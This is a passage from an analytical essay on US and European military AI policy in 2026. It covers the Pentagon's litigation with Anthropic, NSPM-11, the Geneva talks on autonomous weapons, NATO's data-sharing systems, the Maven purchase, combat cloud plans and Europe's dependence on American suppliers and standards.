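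The Pentagon made its two designations of Anthropic under separate legal powers, so the company sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in building Claude further into its systems, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The appeals court's decision rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal supply chains, as Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

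The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, but not whether the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out would be legal. Meanwhile Trump had made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The American government wants protection from its own suppliers, which is very close to what Europeans mean by digital sovereignty. European governments use many of the same suppliers but have no equivalent guarantee.

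### The case for speed and the case for accountability

The American case begins with competition, and Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Commercial models improve so quickly that forces using last year's may have a clearly worse tool than their opponents. Trump added the moral argument that AI can protect soldiers and make attacks precise enough to spare civilians. If he is right, delay also leads to deaths. He also argued that America's competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight.

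ICDS attributes the change in American policy to competition with China. That reading is reasonable and fits what Soare wrote in 2020, but neither Hegseth's strategy nor the public text of NSPM-11 names China. Both refer to adversaries or competitors, and both have classified annexes. ICDS also writes that NSPM-11 calls for protecting models from Chinese influence, but the text refers more generally to foreign AI technologies that threaten American security and to "malicious distillation attacks", in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

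Hegseth weakened the American case by comparing the risks of slowness and misalignment in general, when they vary with the task. A flawed assistant for travel claims wastes time and can be corrected, but a flawed system for choosing targets can kill civilians or friendly troops. Hegseth's 30-day rule does not distinguish between such uses and leaves little time to test a model for unfamiliar military conditions.

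According to ICDS, Europe "does not regard rapid speed as an end in itself" and concentrates on introducing AI in a safe, transparent and accountable way. The reasons are practical as well as moral. Officers need to know why a system recommended a strike so that they can correct the recommendation or answer for it afterwards. An ally that cannot trace a decision made with American software may also become party to an attack that its own rules forbid, as in Oktenli's example.

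But ICDS also wants European allies to speed up the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI and to be able to use advanced models without American help. It says European adoption is uneven. Careful rules do little good if an army has no AI to apply them to, and a long delay is dangerous for countries near Russia. The two sides agree on the need for AI more than their language suggests, but they disagree more about what a military should check before using it.

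### A difference of law or of procedure

The legal gap is narrower than the argument about ethics implies. Hegseth asked for any *lawful* use, and the laws of war still apply to American forces. His strategy did not repeal the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons. Defense One described that policy as a preference for "meaningful human control", but the wording in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment". As Oktenli notes, the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which NATO expert bodies have used, and official American guidance calls its own standard flexible.

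Oktenli contrasts this with Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, in which the governing parties rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban. The contrast is real but limited, because a coalition agreement is a political programme and that government has since left office. An American commander could also apply "appropriate" human judgment in a way that satisfied the German parties, though the standard does not guarantee it.

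However, procedure matters because most American safeguards for military AI are procedures. The ethical principles, much of the testing regime and Directive 3000.09 are policies that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive many of the Pentagon's requirements. A promise to obey the law also doesn't specify which country's law applies. Nearly all European allies are bound by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires governments to review new weapons for legality. The United States has never ratified it, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. A use of AI that is lawful for an American unit will not always be lawful for a European unit fighting alongside it.

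The sharpest legal disagreement is over whether to negotiate new rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 countries met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four countries outside Europe had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). More than 70 countries had already accepted an earlier draft as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Days before the decision, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia seemed likely to oppose negotiations.

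The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. It ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text changed overnight from a "protocol" to an "instrument" and lost the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both powers, but the specific refusals he reports from the last night are Russian. The American role is less well documented. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven proposers, so their proposal can't be taken as a joint position of the European allies.

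Europeans and Americans differ mainly in procedure and emphasis when they apply existing law, and some disagree about whether to add to it. Soare's recommendation of a common approach to governing AI made more progress than one might have expected. Within nineteen months of her brief, NATO's members had agreed on ethical principles, and by 2024 they had agreed that they needed common testing. But they never appointed anyone to check compliance, and Soare had not proposed that they should. In practice, the agreement therefore lasted only as long as Washington wanted it. NATO has not withdrawn its principles, and European governments can still write them into their own contracts and refuse systems that fail their tests. They have less say over American rules, which Soare considered very important. The only task NSPM-11 sets concerning allies is for the State Department to engage them on threats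 from foreign AI and share American findings "as appropriate".

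## Whether allied forces can work together, and on whose software

Allies that agree on rules for AI still have to connect their equipment. Soare's main military worry in her EUISS brief was that AI would make this harder, and she built the argument in four steps:

1. NATO's members use a mix of new equipment and legacy systems, which produce data in forms that do not fit together.
2. A few countries field advanced AI throughout their forces. The rest adopt simpler tools later, or specialise in a niche that makes them useful to the alliance.
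3. Countries with simpler tools come to depend on the advanced ones for operations, joint development of equipment, defence against enemy AI and even collective decisions.
4. Governments with unequal information take longer to agree, which encourages the United States to act alone.

Soare based her forecast on NATO's experience with cyber capabilities, which she thought AI could repeat. The analogy is reasonable, but it can't be used to estimate how large the gap will be. She also gave no measure of how well allied forces worked together in 2020, so there is no baseline for judging whether their cooperation has got worse.

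Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, agree that uneven investment makes it harder for NATO to set common standards. They are more hopeful about niches, and think NATO could help its smaller members find them. If a small country made the alliance's best mine-hunting drones, for example, its allies would need them, even though the country would still need American satellites.

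The brief's argument is weakest on American unilateralism. Soare cites the withdrawal from Syria and the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, but she does not show that AI or better information led the United States to act alone in either case. The United States could have shared everything it knew and still acted without asking its allies.

### American troops and deterrence

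Soare expected American AI to bring Europe benefits, including communications that survive an attack, more reliable supplies and small units that can move quickly. But she feared the same benefits would help politicians in Washington who wanted to save money, bring troops home or send them to Asia.

Besides their fighting role, American soldiers in Europe near the Russian border act as a tripwire, because an attack that killed them would probably bring the United States into the war. A battalion can do this as well as a division, so a smaller force would not necessarily deter Russia less. Stored equipment and automated systems can't act as a tripwire, which supports Soare's doubts about how far they would reassure allies.

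Soare expected AI to come first and American forces to leave Europe afterwards. A reduction in those forces is now coming, but AI does not appear to be the reason. Kliman (2026), in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, a German Marshall Fund paper, expects European governments to need more defence technology because American forces are leaving.

### What Link 16 leaves out

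Forces connected by Link 16, NATO's secure network for sharing battlefield data, can still see less than they should. *NATO's digital arsenal*, written for the European Council on Foreign Relations after NATO's 2026 summit, explains why. A radar receives echoes, or "plots", from everything around it. Its software decides which of them come from a real aircraft or vehicle and turns those into "tracks", or confirmed targets. Link 16 carries the tracks but not the plots, because computers in the 1990s could not have handled them all. Each radar therefore discards the echoes it can't identify before any ally sees them.

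Some of those echoes matter. Suppose that a radar has a one in a hundred chance of mistaking noise for an echo at any given point. Nobody would fire a missile on that evidence. But if three radars record an echo at the same place and moment, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. With raw data, a computer could find the target. With Link 16, all three radars may have thrown the evidence away. (Errors are not always independent, since three radars can all see the same flock of birds.)

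Ukraine's command-and-control system, Delta, takes in raw data (drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals) from every branch of the armed forces, whoever made the equipment, and data centres search it for patterns. Ukrainian forces use Delta to direct artillery and drones, run air defences and evacuate the wounded. ECFR knows of no European army with a single system like it. A French radar may be unable to send raw data to an Israeli command-and-control system simply because different companies wrote the software. Soare found in 2023 that even one country's army, navy and air force often exchanged little data.

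ECFR gives Delta much of the credit for Ukraine's progress on the battlefield in 2026, but offers no figures separating its effect from that of the drones. Delta is also hard for NATO to copy, because NATO has 32 governments, while Ukraine has one and has been fighting for its survival. *Securing the Digital Backbone* (Horan, Romansky and Ellison, 2025) adds that Ukraine lets junior commanders act on what Delta shows them, which many European armed forces resist.

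Ukraine's forces fight with weapons from many donors, which shows that mixed equipment is less of an obstacle than Soare thought. The Jacques Delors Institute's *The digital divide in armaments* (2025) argues that software can make up for the lack of standard models by making equipment of different origins work together. This would help Europe, which has many types of tank. But manufacturers would have to open their systems to one another, and some older equipment would need new sensors and radios before software could connect it to the rest.

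### NATO's digital plans and the purchase of Maven

NATO wants its forces to be ready for multi-domain operations by 2030, with data moving freely among them. In May 2025 it released a Data Strategy, which treats data as a strategic asset and calls for a common approach to handling it. It is also planning a "digital backbone" of shared networks, cloud services and standards.

Horan and colleagues think NATO's methods are too slow for AI. Its projects to connect allied forces often take six months to a year to standardise, test and validate something before installation begins. AI, they say, advances every six months. That comparison rests on a news report from a Microsoft conference, and Microsoft helped pay for their research. Still, a year of preparation is a long time for software under almost any estimate of AI progress.

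Members have been building separate military clouds. France uses Thales, Germany uses Arvato and Italy is working with Leonardo, while the Pentagon relies on four American companies, according to a study by the think tank CEPA that Fox News reported. Many of these systems cannot work with one another. Europe's two next-generation combat aircraft projects could add to the problem, because each is meant to have its own combat cloud.

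NATO moved much faster when it bought a finished American product. On 25 March 2025 it completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company, six months after setting out what it needed. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by NATO's communications agency (NCIA), calls the purchase one of the quickest in the alliance's history. The software shares its name with the Pentagon's Project Maven. Beyond labelling drone video, it combines intelligence, helps to find targets and plan operations, and includes large language models.

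The staff of Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that would run a war, use the software. NATO first tried it in an exercise in May 2025. By August, NATO had deployed it across the command and was teaching exercise planners in Norway to use it, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025). The first serious test was to be Steadfast Duel, a larger exercise that year involving all three of NATO's joint force headquarters. Palantir's engineers develop the system with a growing number of NATO's own programmers and analysts.

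Janes reported that Vice Admiral Morley said NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what the system it had bought could do, and that he urged care over how data enters and leaves it. At the time, the system was running at NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and the joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands, and Norfolk in Virginia was next.

Maven gives NATO's commanders a valuable common picture, but it does not by itself connect a Spanish frigate's radar to a Polish missile battery. National forces still have to supply data in a usable form. NATO became the kind of fast follower Soare had described when it bought Maven, and it now relies on an American company for the software its headquarters would use in a war.

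### A shared cloud and the rules on secrets

At their summit in Ankara on 8 July 2026, NATO's leaders declared that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". A warfighting or combat cloud would let forces from different countries store, process and use shared data during operations. The declaration gives no budget, deadline or technical standard for the cloud. By contrast, NATO (2026) says allies agreed to buy more than $40 billion of counter-drone equipment over five years.

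Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of modernising NATO's forces, presented his plan for the combat cloud to the 32 allies on 25 November 2026, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). The cloud should be operational in 2027. Vandier draws on lessons from Ukraine and wants companies to play a large part. A year is very little time for this, and "operational" may mean only that a few headquarters can use it.

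Secrecy may limit the cloud more than technology does. Vandier has warned that outdated security rules limit the allies' ability to share classified information, which hinders NATO's use of AI, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), which cites Rapporteur. Sputnik is a Russian state agency with an interest in making NATO look weak, but Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, had described a similar problem months earlier. He said that the allies shared even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, as Wentling reported in May in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026).

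AI makes the problem worse because its purpose is to combine information from different sources. If software merges a satellite image that five countries may see with drone video that 30 may see, somebody has to decide who may see the result. Asking an officer to decide each time would lose most of the speed AI was supposed to provide. Applying the strictest rule automatically would be quick, but many allies would see very little, and this would build the unequal information Soare describes into the system.

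The rules also protect secrets, however. One careless government can expose the secrets of 31 others, and larger shared stores of data make each leak more damaging. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) notes that an intelligence leak from the American administration had made Europeans question how NATO's strongest member handles military secrets. Sorting data by how much harm its release would do, and sharing the least sensitive data by default, would be safer than relaxing the rules for everything.

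### The case against American standards

ECFR welcomes the Ankara pledge but fears that the United States will choose the common standards. Whoever controls a standard can influence how its users fight, what they can connect and when they can upgrade. ECFR's main example is the Government Reference Architecture (GRA), American software that lets drones from different manufacturers run on a common foundation.

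GRA is nominally open source, so anyone should be able to read and change the code, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution. Developers at two European drone manufacturers told ECFR that they could not see substantial parts of the code. A government that adopted GRA as it stands could not check everything the software does on its own drones or adapt it freely. Two companies are a small sample, and they may have commercial reasons to prefer another standard, but governments can easily verify whether the code is available.

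Export law adds to the risk. Parts of GRA fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military technology, so Europeans might need Washington's permission to sell drones built around it. ITAR has already restricted the use of European missiles. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data came under ITAR, which gave Washington a say in where the missiles could be used.

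ECFR wants an independent multinational body to certify and distribute the shared systems, and all participating governments to be able to read their source code. Its model is Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt but none controls, and whose core is maintained by a foundation. If the United States refuses, ECFR wants the EU to build its own architecture with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine.

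The Linux model is attractive but would be harder to apply to weapons. Code that 32 governments can read is more likely to reach Russia, and a multinational body might be as slow as NATO's existing standards process. ECFR also does not consider that a separate European architecture would make it harder for European forces to fight beside American ones, unless someone built a reliable connection between the European and American systems. This is the outcome Soare most wanted to avoid.

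### How much independence Europe can afford

Chatham House accepts that dependence on American companies is risky but argues that Europe can't end it soon. These companies provide the cloud services that many European forces use, and there are few alternatives. Building a fully independent system would be very expensive and could take decades. Chatham House therefore recommends a NATO-wide approach to data sharing, in which Europeans take the lead and state clearly what they expect from private suppliers.

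Events since then have supported its view of the present. Tucker (2026) reports in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* that in September 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members. Vandier gave a similar assessment in The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. He blamed decades of underinvestment in cloud computing and chips, and said that European companies must prove they can deliver working systems quickly. He thought Europe should for now aim to control its own data, intellectual property and decisions about sharing information.

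But other events in the same year supported ECFR's fears. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, the US government decides which allies may use the AI models most capable in cyber operations, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Jacques Delors Institute gives the older example of the F-35, whose manufacturer has access to sensitive data and controls the keys needed to use the aircraft. The institute wants Europeans to borrow money for their own military cloud.

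The dependence is partly mutual. Kliman counts eight contracts between Europe's five leading defence start-ups and the US government, and six between America's top five and European governments. These numbers don't show how much the contracts are worth or whether either side could manage without them. American investors also provided over a third of the nearly $9 billion invested in European defence technology companies in 2025.

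ECFR and Chatham House disagree less than they seem to, because ECFR mostly discusses standards that NATO has yet to choose, while Chatham House mostly discusses services that Europe already uses. A government can rent American cloud storage today and move its data later, if the contract allows it. Leaving a standard is much harder, because every drone and radar built to it makes changing more expensive. Europeans therefore have good reason to buy American services now while insisting that the common standards stay open.

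They could also demand contracts that let them inspect the code, take their data elsewhere and keep a system running if the supplier withdraws. Horan and colleagues recommend using several cloud providers, so that NATO does not rely on one company or country. That protects against a technical failure at one supplier, but it does little against a US government decision to restrict access if all the suppliers are American.

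### Shared machines and national limits

Even an open standard would not settle Oktenli's question of whose limits on lethal action apply when allies share a kill chain. Oktenli writes that NATO has largely succeeded in making its machines work together but has not done the same for the authority to use them. The evidence from Link 16, national clouds and security rules suggests that he overstates NATO's success with the machines. His argument about authority doesn't depend on that success, and it becomes more important as the connections improve, because one ally's permissive rule can then more easily commit the others to a strike they never authorised.

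Oktenli doubts that the coalition's commander could settle such differences in time, because NATO's targeting procedure moves through deliberate phases, with decisions for the commander along the way, while autonomous systems are meant to act faster. But a commander can also set limits beforehand. In Afghanistan many governments placed "caveats" on what their troops could do, and NATO commanders planned around them. Oktenli's proposal for machine-readable national rules would turn such caveats into software, which makes it more practical than it may sound.

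Kliman argues that the allies lack even a baseline standard for military AI, and that they could agree first on less contentious uses: logistics, cyber defence and intelligence processing. Logistics is a good place to begin because mistakes there rarely kill anyone. Intelligence is harder to separate from lethal force. Maven both combines intelligence and supports targeting, so a rule for one will soon affect the other.

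### Metrics and standards since 2020

Soare's second recommendation included metrics and standards for interoperability. NATO has made some progress on standards, with a data strategy, a design for its digital backbone and a plan for a combat cloud. But its members have not agreed on who will control the software, and they may settle this through what they buy before they reach an agreement. Once headquarters have trained on Maven and stored their data with AWS, other systems will have to work with both.

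There has been much less progress on metrics. NATO's revised AI strategy lists "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance" among its desired outcomes, but doesn't specify how much growth would be enough. Soare did not propose any measures either. NATO could, for example, record how long it takes for one country's radar data to reach another country's missile battery, what share of allied systems can exchange data without a custom-built converter, and how many hours officials need to clear a piece of intelligence for release. If it began measuring these now, it could compare figures from before the combat cloud with those from 2027.
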